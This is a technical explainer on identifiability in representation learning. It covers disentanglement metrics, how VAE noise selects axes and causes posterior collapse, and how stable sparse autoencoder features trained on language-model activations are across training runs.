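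Assumptions about the trained network are easier to examine, because anyone can probe its decoder. In the digit experiment, Nelson and colleagues measured how much the decoder stretched small steps in ten random directions at each of 1,000 codes. This sample can miss the worst distortion, so it gives only a lower bound on L. One can also retrain the network and compare the codes directly. Both checks provide evidence about whether runs agree with each other, but not about whether they recover the true factors.

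A biologist who wants a classifier that works on new plates doesn't need to know what the coordinates mean, because they can test the classifier on new plates. But someone who wants to report that coordinate 12 measures cell division needs independent evidence, such as an experiment that changes only cell division.

One can also drop the assumption and measure the remaining ambiguity. In the model of binary variables described earlier, this ambiguity shrinks quickly as the number of variables grows. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* proves that, for almost every parameter value, some ambiguity remains even if one fixes the mean, the variance and any finite number of further moments of the latent distribution. The model requires each variable to depend on a weighted sum of the factors through a known function, which is plausible for questionnaire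 answers but not for the pixels of a moving object.

### Scores that mislead

Measuring success is difficult even on synthetic images with known factors. In the 2018 benchmark, five of the six disentanglement scores tended to rise and fall together, though how closely varied between datasets. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that what counts as disentangled differs systematically between the scores.

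Joshi and colleagues tested such scores on codes they computed from the factors by formula, so they knew the right answer. Besides the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), they examined DCI-D, which is computed by training a predictor for each factor and checking whether each coordinate matters for predicting only one factor. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Constructed code | Score | Result | Why it is wrong |
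|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten independent factors, the rest missing | MCC | 1.00 | Nine factors are lost |
| Random numbers | MCC | 0.83 | The code contains no information |
| Linear mixtures, ten coordinates per factor | DCI-D | About 0.80 | The factors are mixed |
| Each factor spread over its own ten coordinates | MCC | About 0.65 | Nothing is mixed or lost |

Because MCC uses one coordinate per factor, it ignores factors without a matching coordinate and undervalues factors that need several. Its high score for random numbers arises by chance. With n examples, the correlation between unrelated quantities is typically about 1/√n, but MCC picks the best match among m coordinates, which raises the correlation to roughly √(2 ln m / n).

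Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable once the number of coordinates, m, exceeds about a tenth of the number of examples, n, and warn that studies of language models often exceed this limit. Their formula suggests that the number of examples matters more than the ratio. For 4,096 coordinates and 500 examples, it gives a chance score of only about 0.18, although m is about eight times n. Whichever matters more, reporting the score of a random code alongside the real one, as they advise, shows what score to expect by chance.

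The R² of a linear regression handled random codes and extra coordinates better than the other scores, but it cannot detect mixing, as the circuit example showed. None of the scores accounted for the fact that a code can safely omit a factor that is determined by two others, such as voltage in that circuit when the code contains current and resistance.

The comparison of autoencoders with and without ICA used modularity, which belongs to a different family of scores. Its autoencoders had twice as many coordinates as factors. At this ratio, all the scores that Joshi and colleagues tested still separated mixed codes from unmixed ones, so extra coordinates alone are unlikely to explain ICA's gains on the rendered images.

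## Variational autoencoders: how noise in the code picks its axes, and when the code is ignored

Nelson and colleagues applied ICA after training because an ordinary autoencoder has no preferred axes. A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds random noise to each code before decoding it, and this noise favours certain axes during training. The VAE's training objective can also leave some or all of the code unused.

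### The objective

For each observation x, the encoder of a VAE outputs a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for every code coordinate. Training draws a code z from normal distributions with these means and variances, independently for each coordinate, and the decoder g turns z into a reconstruction. The loss for one observation is

E‖x − g(z)‖²/(2s²) + ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²).

The first term is the reconstruction loss, averaged over the noise and divided by twice the decoder's noise variance s². The second is a penalty for departing from the prior, a standard normal distribution. Coordinate j adds nothing to the penalty if μⱼ = 0 and σⱼ = 1, but then it carries no information about x. If μⱼ = 2 and σⱼ = 0.1, it adds about 3.8. The β-VAE multiplies the penalty by β. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, point out that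 changing s² and the learning rate together has the same effect on the network's updates as this multiplication.

The loss comes from a probabilistic model, in which z follows the prior and x equals g(z) plus normal noise of variance s². Computing the likelihood p(x) exactly would require an integral over all codes. The VAE instead maximises a lower bound, which equals the negative of the loss apart from terms that depend only on s² and the number of dimensions. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, use another form of the same bound:

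log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)).

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution and p(z|x) is the exact posterior, the distribution of codes that the model implies for x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise.

### Rotation changes the bound but not the likelihood

Rotating a standard normal code and undoing the rotation in the decoder leaves the likelihood unchanged, as in the example of position and colour. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) prove this in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* and show that the bound also stays the same if the encoder can rotate its noise along with the code. A standard VAE encoder can't do that, because its noise is independent across coordinates.

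The data from the linear example have variances 9, 4 and 1. With s² = 1, the decoder g(z) = (√8·z₁, √3·z₂, 0) fits them exactly, since 8 + 1 = 9, 3 + 1 = 4 and 0 + 1 = 1. For any x, the exact posterior has variances 1/9 and 1/4 and no correlation. The encoder can match this posterior, and the bound then equals the log-likelihood.

After a 45° rotation of the code, the likely codes for x form a tilted ellipse. Independent noise can only produce an upright ellipse, and the best one has a variance of 1/6.5 in both directions. The bound is then lower than the log-likelihood by ½ log(6.5²/36), or 0.08.

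| Rotation of the code | Encoder's noise variances | Log-likelihood minus bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.111 and 0.250 | 0 |
| 22.5° | 0.121 and 0.211 | 0.042 |
| 45° | 0.154 and 0.154 | 0.080 |
| 90° | 0.250 and 0.111 | 0 |

The bound is highest when each coordinate follows one principal axis. Lucas and colleagues prove this for any linear VAE, provided the variances along the axes differ.

### Why the decoder's columns become orthogonal

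A similar argument works for nonlinear decoders when the noise is small. The decoder's Jacobian J is the matrix of its derivatives at a given code. Its column cⱼ describes how the reconstruction changes when coordinate j changes slightly.

Noise ε in the code moves the reconstruction by about Jε. Because the coordinates have independent noise, this adds Σⱼ σⱼ²‖cⱼ‖² to the average squared error. The part of the loss that depends on σⱼ² is therefore

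½ [σⱼ²(1 + ‖cⱼ‖²/s²) − log σⱼ²],

which is lowest at σⱼ² = 1/(1 + ‖cⱼ‖²/s²). Coordinates with a large effect on the reconstruction thus get little noise. Putting this value back into the loss and letting s become small leaves Σⱼ log‖cⱼ‖, plus terms that are the same for every rotation. So the loss is lower when the product of the column lengths is smaller.

With two coordinates, the columns span a parallelogram whose area does not change when the code rotates. The area is the product of the column lengths times the sine of the angle between them, so the product is at least as large as the area and equals it only if the columns are orthogonal. In the example, the columns are orthogonal with lengths √8 and √3, so the product and the area are both 4.90. After a 45° rotation, both lengths are √5.5 and the product is 5.5. The difference in the loss is log(5.5/4.90), or 0.116. The gap of 0.080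 approaches this value as s shrinks.

Rolínek and colleagues derived this preference from an approximation to the loss that people use in practice. Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022) proved a sharper version in *Embrace the Gap*. As s approaches zero, the best achievable bound approaches the log-likelihood minus the log of the ratio of the product of the column lengths to the volume the columns span. Their proof assumes an invertible decoder and a code with as many dimensions as the observation, which image models don't have.

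*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) uses an identity for the best noise covariance that is exact even when the noise isn't small. The identity contains JᵀJ, where J is the decoder's Jacobian, and a term for the decoder's curvature, both averaged over the encoder's noise. Independent noise therefore encourages the columns of J to be orthogonal on average but doesn't guarantee it at every code.

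Rolínek and colleagues tested the mechanism by training a β-VAE whose encoder could also produce correlated noise. These are their results on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes. The distance from orthogonality is zero when the columns are orthogonal.

| Model | Distance from orthogonality | Disentanglement score |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| VAE | 1.08 | 0.21 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 1.62 | 0.09 |
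| β-VAE with correlated noise | 1.73 | 0.12 |
| Random decoder | 1.86 | – |

Allowing correlated noise removed nearly all of the β-VAE's advantage, which is strong evidence that independent noise causes it. However, the best disentanglement score was only 0.33 out of 1.

### When the preference disappears or misleads

*On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) studies encoders between these two extremes, whose noise may be correlated within blocks of coordinates but not between them. It reports that JᵀJ tends to have the same block structure for these encoders. Rotations within a block then have no effect on the bound.

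The preference also disappears if the columns are orthogonal and equally long. If the data variances are 4, 4 and 1, the likely codes for each x form a circle, which looks the same after any rotation. Coordinates that the decoder ignores have columns of length zero, so rotating them among themselves also changes nothing.

Orthogonal columns can still describe the wrong factors. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) gives the example of a ball on a field. Either x and y or distance and angle from the centre can describe its position, and the columns are orthogonal in both cases. The distribution of positions can help to choose between the two descriptions. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a square field, x and y are independent but distance and angle are not. On a round field, the reverse is true.

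Simon and colleagues prove that if at most one factor is Gaussian, orthogonal columns and independent factors together determine the factors, up to their order and a rescaling of each. Their theorem also assumes a smooth, invertible decoder and places a condition on how its column directions vary. They present the result as a challenge to the claim that disentanglement without labels is impossible. It doesn't contradict Locatello and colleagues' theorem, because it excludes the mixed decoders they construct. As with Nelson and colleagues' distance condition, we can't tell from the images alone whether the true decoder meets this requirement.

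Experiments by Reizinger and colleagues illustrate the risk. On artificial data whose true decoder had orthogonal columns, VAEs recovered the factors well, but they did worse when a further linear map made the columns less orthogonal. On images of simple shapes that varied in position, size and colour, the best VAE's coordinates correlated with the true factors at 0.93 to 0.996. The researchers left out shape and rotation, which they expected to cause problems. They suspect that the true decoders for the datasets in the disentanglement benchmark did not have orthogonal columns.

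### Two separate codes for one observation

Suppose the decoder is g(z) = z², the observation is 4 and s = 0.5. The exact posterior has two narrow peaks, near 2 and −2, but the encoder can output only one bell curve.

The divergence in the bound averages log(q/p) over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution q, where p is the posterior. A curve wide enough to cover both peaks would often produce codes near 0, where p is tiny and log(q/p) is very large. A narrow curve around 2 almost never produces codes near −2, so missing that peak adds little to the divergence. Around 2 the narrow curve is about twice as high as p, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69, however narrow the peaks are. The loss is about 4.1 for the best curve near 2 and 21.4 for the best curve centred on 0.

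Training on labelled codes averages over the true codes instead, so the single curve in the earlier example was centred on 0. Bonheme (2023), in *The Polarised Regime of Variational Autoencoders*, calls the direction of the KL divergence used in VAEs "mode-seeking" and the opposite direction "zero-avoiding".

Near 2, the encoder's standard deviation is only 0.12, which doesn't reflect that −2 is just as probable. With much larger decoder noise (s = 4), the two peaks merge into one at 0, and the best curve is centred there.

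If the decoder is learned, training can also remove the tie. A decoder that gives each observation one code can reach the same likelihood without the loss of 0.69.

### Unused coordinates

In the linear model, the best decoder column for a principal axis of variance v has length √(v − s²). If s² is larger than v, the best column is zero, because the model treats all variation along that axis as noise. The encoder sets μⱼ = 0 and σⱼ = 1 for the unused coordinate, which makes its penalty zero. With data variances of 9, 4 and 1, the code has two active coordinates if s² = 1, one if s² = 5, and none if s² = 10.

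Nonlinear VAEs usually show the same split between active and passive coordinates, which researchers call the polarised regime. Passive coordinates need not be a problem, since the designer may have provided more coordinates than the data require. Bonheme uses the split to choose the length of the code, and proves that if models in this regime have highly similar representations, they have the same number of active coordinates.

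Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 code coordinates on handwritten digits. They counted a coordinate as unused if its penalty was below 0.01 for at least 99% of the images. They either kept s² fixed or let training adjust it from the same starting value:

| Starting s² | Unused coordinates, s² fixed | Unused coordinates, s² learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
| 1 | 27% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 29% |
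| 0.01 | 0% | 23% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 27% |

The learned values of s² all ended between 1.18 and 1.32, yet the share of unused coordinates ranged from 23% to 74%. The linear theory doesn't explain this difference, so the starting point must have affected which solution training found. The models with 48% unused coordinates had the highest bound, so using more of the code did not always give a better fit.

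### When the whole code carries no information

Posterior collapse means that the posterior equals the prior for every observation. Researchers also use the term when this happens to only some coordinates. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2021), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, prove that, with exact inference, full collapse occurs exactly when the likelihood p(x|z) of the data does not depend on z. The proof uses Bayes' rule:

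p(z|x) = p(z) · p(x|z)/p(x).

If p(x|z) is the same for all z, it equals its average, p(x), so the posterior equals the prior. Conversely, if the posterior equals the prior, the ratio p(x|z)/p(x) is 1 for every z.

Wang and colleagues call a collapsed latent non-identifiable, but this is a different problem from rotation. With rotation, many decoders fit equally well, but once the decoder is fixed, each observation still gives information about its code. After collapse, observing x doesn't change how plausible any code is, even with the decoder fixed. The decoder g(z) = z² lies between these cases, because an observation of 4 shows that the code is near 2 or −2 but not which.

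The two problems can occur together. Wang and colleagues consider data from two well-separated clusters and a model that draws a cluster label, draws a continuous code from that label's distribution, and decodes the code with a very flexible network. The model can reach the maximum likelihood either by giving the two labels different code distributions or by giving them the same one and having the decoder produce both clusters from it. The objective doesn't determine which solution is learned, but the label is informative only in the first.

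### A decoder that cannot repeat itself

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues built decoders that are always one-to-one, so that different codes give different distributions of x. They built these decoders from Brenier maps, which are gradients of convex functions. For example, the gradient of z⁴/4 is z³, which always increases and so never takes the same value twice. They placed one Brenier map before a step that adds dimensions and another after it, and trained the model with the usual bound.

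They compared it with several other methods, including one by He and colleagues that gives the encoder extra updates early in training. The table gives the share of active coordinates, with the log-likelihood on test data in brackets (higher is better):

| Data | VAE | Extra encoder updates | One-to-one decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing images | 0.1 (−258.8) | 0.4 (−248.5) | 1.0 (−242.3) |
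| Omniglot, handwritten characters | 0.02 (−862.1) | 0.5 (−849.4) | 1.0 (−820.3) |
| Yahoo text | 0.0 (−519.7) | 0.3 (−518.6) | 0.8 (−519.5) |
| Yelp text | 0.0 (−635.9) | 0.2 (−631.0) | 0.7 (−634.2) |

The one-to-one decoder kept the most coordinates active on all four datasets. It also fitted the images best, but the extra encoder updates gave a slightly better fit on text. The one-to-one decoder took more computation to train, because each step computes gradients of a gradient.

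The guarantee covers only exact collapse. The decoder g(z) = 0.001z is one-to-one, but with s = 1 the posterior variance is 0.999999, so the code is almost useless. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is. Requiring a one-to-one decoder also doesn't remove the rotation ambiguity, because the decoder stays one-to-one when its input is rotated. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model as a whole may still be non-identifiable.

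### Does the model or the training cause collapse?

The theorem describes a collapsed model but doesn't explain how training produces one. He et al. studied this on artificial sequences by tracking the means of the exact posterior and of the encoder's distribution for 500 observations. Both sets of means started near zero. The exact posteriors then began to differ between observations, but the encoder's outputs hardly changed. Because the bound penalises the mismatch between the two distributions, training pulled the exact posteriors back towards the prior, and the model collapsed. With extra encoder updates, the two sets of means moved together and the code stayed informative. This explanation is consistent with the theorem, because the likelihood in the collapsed model doesn't depend on z, but it attributes the collapse to the training process.

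Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects?*, attribute collapse in deep autoencoders to bad local minima, and prove that even small nonlinear changes to a linear decoder can create such minima. Lucas and colleagues found that the exact likelihood of a linear model can also have local maxima where the code collapses if s² is fixed too high, and that using the bound instead adds no others. Wang and colleagues concede that approximate inference can also cause collapse, because if the encoder's family of distributions is too restrictive, its output can collapse to the prior even when the exact posterior does not.

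More recently, researchers have tried to predict collapse or prevent it without restricting the decoder. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a threshold for VAEs with normal noise, including nonlinear ones. The collapsed solution becomes stable when s² exceeds the largest variance along any principal axis of the data, as in the linear example at s² = 10. In a test on artificial data whose largest variance was 1, the penalty fell to zero as s² reached 1. But stability only means that small changes don't improve the solution, so a very different solution may still be better. The threshold also doesn't cover text decoders that see the previous words, since these can predict much of the text without a code.

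*Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) defines collapse for individual observations and adds a loss term, inspired by one-to-one functions, that works with any architecture. *λ-VAE* (2026) treats the split into active and passive coordinates as both a sign and a further cause of collapse, and tries to counter it by equalising variances.

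Retraining from a different starting point or with extra encoder updates is a practical way to separate these explanations. If this gives an informative code and a clearly higher bound, the original run was stuck in a poor solution. If the bound is about the same, using the code improves the objective little, if at all, and longer training is unlikely to help.

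## Sparse autoencoders trained on language-model activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents each observation with a code that is longer than the observation itself, often ten times as long or more, and nearly all of the code's entries are zero. The SAE uses different entries for different observations, whereas a variational autoencoder with more code coordinates than it needs leaves the spare ones unused for every observation.

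A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers represents every token by a list of numbers called an activation. These activations are the observations on which the autoencoder is trained. In Pythia-160M, a small model that researchers often use in these studies, an activation has 768 entries. Single entries are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for other directions in the 768-dimensional space, hoping that each direction stands for one concept and that an activation is the sum of the directions for the few concepts that apply to the current token.

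The decoder of an SAE is a matrix D whose columns d₁, …, d_K are directions of length 1. Together they form the dictionary. The reconstruction of an activation is

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K + b,

where b is the same vector for every observation. The encoder multiplies x − b by a second matrix and then sets most of the results to zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries, often between 20 and 100 out of many thousands. A ReLU SAE sets negative entries to zero and is kept sparse by an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the code entries to the loss.

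Researchers call a code entry together with its direction a feature. To interpret a feature, they collect the texts in which its entry is not zero and look for what these have in common. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe one feature that responds to percent signs after numbers and another that responds to adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes". Researchers also remove or strengthen features to change what a model does. Some hope to list every feature of a model and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie, which assumes that there is a single correct list.

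Sparsity rules out most of the linear transformations of the code that a linear autoencoder's decoder could undo. A matrix that mixes two code entries makes both nonzero in many codes where only one was, which breaks the TopK limit or raises the L1 penalty. The order of the features remains arbitrary, and other ambiguities may remain depending on the dictionary.

### One vector, two sparse codes

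Take a dictionary of three directions in the plane:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose an SAE's dictionary contains the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.6, 0.8) equals both d₁ + d₃ and 1.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, so the codes (1, 0, 1) and (1.6, 0.8, 0) both reconstruct it exactly. Each code has two nonzero entries, so the objective of a TopK SAE with k = 2 is the same for both. An L1 penalty is lower for the first, whose entries add up to 2 instead of 2.4.

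The two codes differ by (−0.6, −0.8, 1), which D maps to zero because d₃ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂. In general, two codes with at most k nonzero entries each differ in at most 2k places. If two different codes of this kind give the same reconstruction, some set of at most 2k directions is linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set. When the spark is larger than 2k, no vector has two codes with k or fewer nonzero entries. The spark in the example is 3, so no vector has two codes with one nonzero entry each, but a vector can have two codes with two nonzero entries or fewer.

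An SAE also has to learn its dictionary. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) adapt an older theorem to this case in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. If two dictionaries meet the spark condition and both reconstruct a certain large set of examples exactly, using k nonzero entries for each example, then the dictionaries are the same apart from the order and scale of their features.

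They argue that TopK training leads towards these conditions, because it limits each code to k active entries and rewards exact reconstruction. To obtain the spark condition, they also assume that the encoder can recover every possible k-sparse code from its reconstruction, whereas training only tests codes that occur in the data. The number of examples is also a difficulty, because the theorem assumes k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary. This is 940,800 examples for 16 features with three active, and about 10¹³³ for 16,384 features with 20 active. Fewer may suffice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The theorem proves that a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can be identifiable, which some researchers had doubted, but it doesn't establish whether the dictionaries of real SAEs are identifiable.

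### How many features come back after retraining

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on Pythia-160M activations from the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The SAEs differed only in their random seed. Because the order of features is arbitrary, they paired features across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

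They computed one pairing from the decoder's directions and another from the encoder's. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosines were at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46° or less). Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

The share of features without a counterpart fell only slowly with more seeds. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia activations, about 35% of the features in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature matched to it, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words.

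ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found the same difference on the language model GPT-2 with dictionaries of 16,384 features. The paper calls a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a feature whose cosine similarity to it is 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% do.

| SAE | Active features per token | FVE | Stable | Unstable |
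|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

With about as many active features as the TopK SAE, the ReLU SAE was more stable but reconstructed worse. It needed almost three times as many active features to reconstruct nearly as well as the TopK SAE did with 32. The L1 penalty favors some equally sparse codes over others, which may explain part of the ReLU SAE's stability, though neither team tested this. Duplicate features may also inflate its measured stability. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found many nearly identical directions in ReLU dictionaries, and Gerasimov and colleagues allowed several features to match the same partner.

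Paulo and Belrose think the runs get stuck in different local optima, which would not prove non-identifiability in the strict sense. Longer training does not remove the disagreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off near 8%.

### Why another team found more agreement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues report much higher agreement for TopK SAEs, 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Google's Gemma-2-2B. These numbers are average cosines after pairing, with no cut-off, rather than percentages of shared features. If 60% of pairs had a cosine of 0.98 and the rest 0.55, the average would be 0.81, although only 60% of the features would pass a cut-off of 0.7.

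The cut-off doesn't explain the whole gap. For Pythia, the researchers also report that 83% of pairs had cosines above 0.58. Together with the average of 0.82, this implies that more than half of the pairs were above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose found 42%, though they also required the encoders to agree.

The studies also differ in dictionary size. Song, Muhamed and colleagues used 16,384 features on Pythia, half as many as Paulo and Belrose. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that the match rate between seeds fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the largest dictionary also had twice as many active features. Choi and colleagues saw a sharper decline on artificial data with 768 dimensions and known true directions, where the average cosine between a TopK SAE's learned directions and the true ones fell from 0.98 with 3,072 directions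 to 0.18 with 12,288. They suggest that this sensitivity may explain why earlier studies of artificial data reached opposite conclusions.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues also tried several settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest agreement, which for Pythia was k = 20. The choice of k can make a large difference. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs at each of three values of k, all with 8,192 features, on the smaller Pythia-70M. The share of features that recurred in both other runs was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. Most features at k = 256 were hardly ever active, but only about 16% of the rest recurred.

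Agreement usually rises with more training, yet Song, Muhamed and colleagues found higher agreement than Paulo and Belrose despite training on 500 million tokens rather than 8 billion. Their smaller dictionary and selected settings must have outweighed the effect of shorter training.

The two teams also disagree about which type of SAE is more stable. In the experiments by Song, Muhamed and colleagues, ReLU SAEs scored only 0.47 on Pythia and 0.57 on Gemma. Many of their ReLU features on Pythia were very rarely active, and rare features agreed least between runs. Among TopK features, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most frequent. A ReLU SAE with few rare features could do much better, so these results don't show that either type is more stable in general.

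Most of these comparisons probably understate the problem. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used the same data order in every run, and Lim and colleagues suspect this makes features easier to match.

### What the unstable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 activations to estimate how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run (stable) or in almost none (unstable). The researchers then removed randomly chosen features of each kind and measured how much worse the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions became. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often, but removing the unstable features still did much less damage.

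The unstable features mostly responded to surface details of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written explanations, compared with 11% for stable features. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the explanations for unstable features and 32% of those for stable features.

However, the directions of unstable features were concentrated in a part of the activation space with fewer effective dimensions, and this part was much the same from run to run. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as they did for the first run's.

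Similarly, a linear autoencoder finds the same plane in every run but may find different axes within it. To test whether this ambiguity could explain the unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 lying in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so this dictionary has a spark of only 3.

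The evidence for this explanation is weaker on GPT-2. The unstable features had an effective dimension of around 450 to 500, far more than the two of a plane. This is 59% to 65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that other mechanisms may cause some of the instability.

Lim and colleagues found that features closer to their ten nearest neighbours were more likely to recur, and that this closeness was the best single predictor of recurrence. They had expected features with close neighbours to be less stable, because a crowded region should leave more freedom to choose directions. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so the matches were not just due to chance in a crowded region. This finding also seems to conflict with the earlier result, but both can hold because features can share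 a few hundred dimensions without having close neighbours.

Lim and colleagues' predictor needs only one trained SAE. Combined with five other simple statistics, it ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. This takes much less compute than retraining, but it is less reliable for any single feature.

### A stable dictionary can have unstable codes

Two SAEs can learn the same three directions in the plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and still encode the point (1.6, 0.8) differently, one as (1, 0, 1) and the other as (1.6, 0.8, 0). *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves a general version of this. For any sparsity level k of at least 2, there is a dictionary for which two continuous encoders achieve the same reconstruction with different active features. The proof uses a contrived dictionary whose directions all lie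 in a k-dimensional space. The theorem therefore shows that a stable dictionary does not guarantee the same active features, but it does not show that typical dictionaries have this problem.

Features with matching directions can still have different effects on a model's output. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from a model that processes images, then separately removed the matching feature from another training run. A pair passed if the two resulting changes in the model's output differed by at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. Removing matched features can have different effects because they can add the same direction but be active on different parts of an image.

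The spark condition rules out two perfect codes, but real reconstructions are imperfect, and then a stronger condition is necessary. The restricted isometry property requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most a given number of nonzero entries. In words, D roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. Let that number be 2k, and suppose that two k-sparse codes z and z′ both reconstruct x to within a distance ε. Their reconstructions are then at most 2ε apart. Since z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, the condition gives

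‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ).

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the codes are at most 0.28 apart. In the plane, D maps the vector (−0.6, −0.8, 1), which has length 1.41, to zero. This forces δ to be at least 1, so the bound no longer applies.

Nobody can check this condition directly for a large dictionary, because with 4,096 features and k = 40 there are about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 directions to examine. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello therefore require it only for the features active in at least one of two randomly drawn observations. They prove that if two SAEs meet this approximate condition and reconstruct well everywhere, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, apart from order and sign. The remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

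The theorem also requires varied data. For each feature, some pairs of observations must share only that feature, and any two features must sometimes occur apart. Another assumption concerns how much code values vary within each set of active features. After the paper was accepted, the three researchers used GPT-6 Astra to help translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They found that their original assumption about code values was too weak and replaced it.

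To encourage the condition during training, they add a penalty computed by summing each direction's squared cosines with the other directions in a set, then averaging the sums. For the three directions in the plane, the sums are 0.36, 0.64 and 1, so the penalty is 0.67. Perpendicular directions have a penalty of zero. During training, the set consists of the 2k features with the largest encoder outputs, so it includes the features that came closest to being active.

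On Pythia-160M, this reduced the average penalty from 0.183 to 0.114. But a low average does not guarantee that the condition holds. If a set of 80 directions contained four pairs of exact duplicates and were otherwise perpendicular, its penalty would be only 0.1, yet the duplicates would make the codes ambiguous.

The penalty is one of three changes to the TopK SAE. Another allows negative code entries, so the dictionary no longer needs separate features for a direction and its opposite. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines the code in five steps. The table shows results as these changes are added one at a time. "Directions" is the average cosine similarity between paired features. "Active sets" is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

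| Model | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: active sets | Pythia: directions | Pythia: active sets | Pythia: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| + negative entries | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| + penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| + five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On artificial data with independently drawn directions, the complete method makes the runs almost identical. On Pythia, most of the benefit comes from allowing negative entries. With 40 active features per token, two ordinary TopK runs share about 23 of them, and two runs with negative entries share about 31. Adding the penalty reduces this agreement, and the five-step encoder reduces it to slightly below the ordinary TopK level, even though it gives the best reconstruction. The penalty does help when the researchers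 compute codes from the learned dictionaries with a standard search algorithm instead of the trained encoder. With the trained encoder on the image model DINOv2, it also raises the agreement of active sets from 0.524 to 0.585. The researchers suspect that the remaining instability comes mainly from optimisation.

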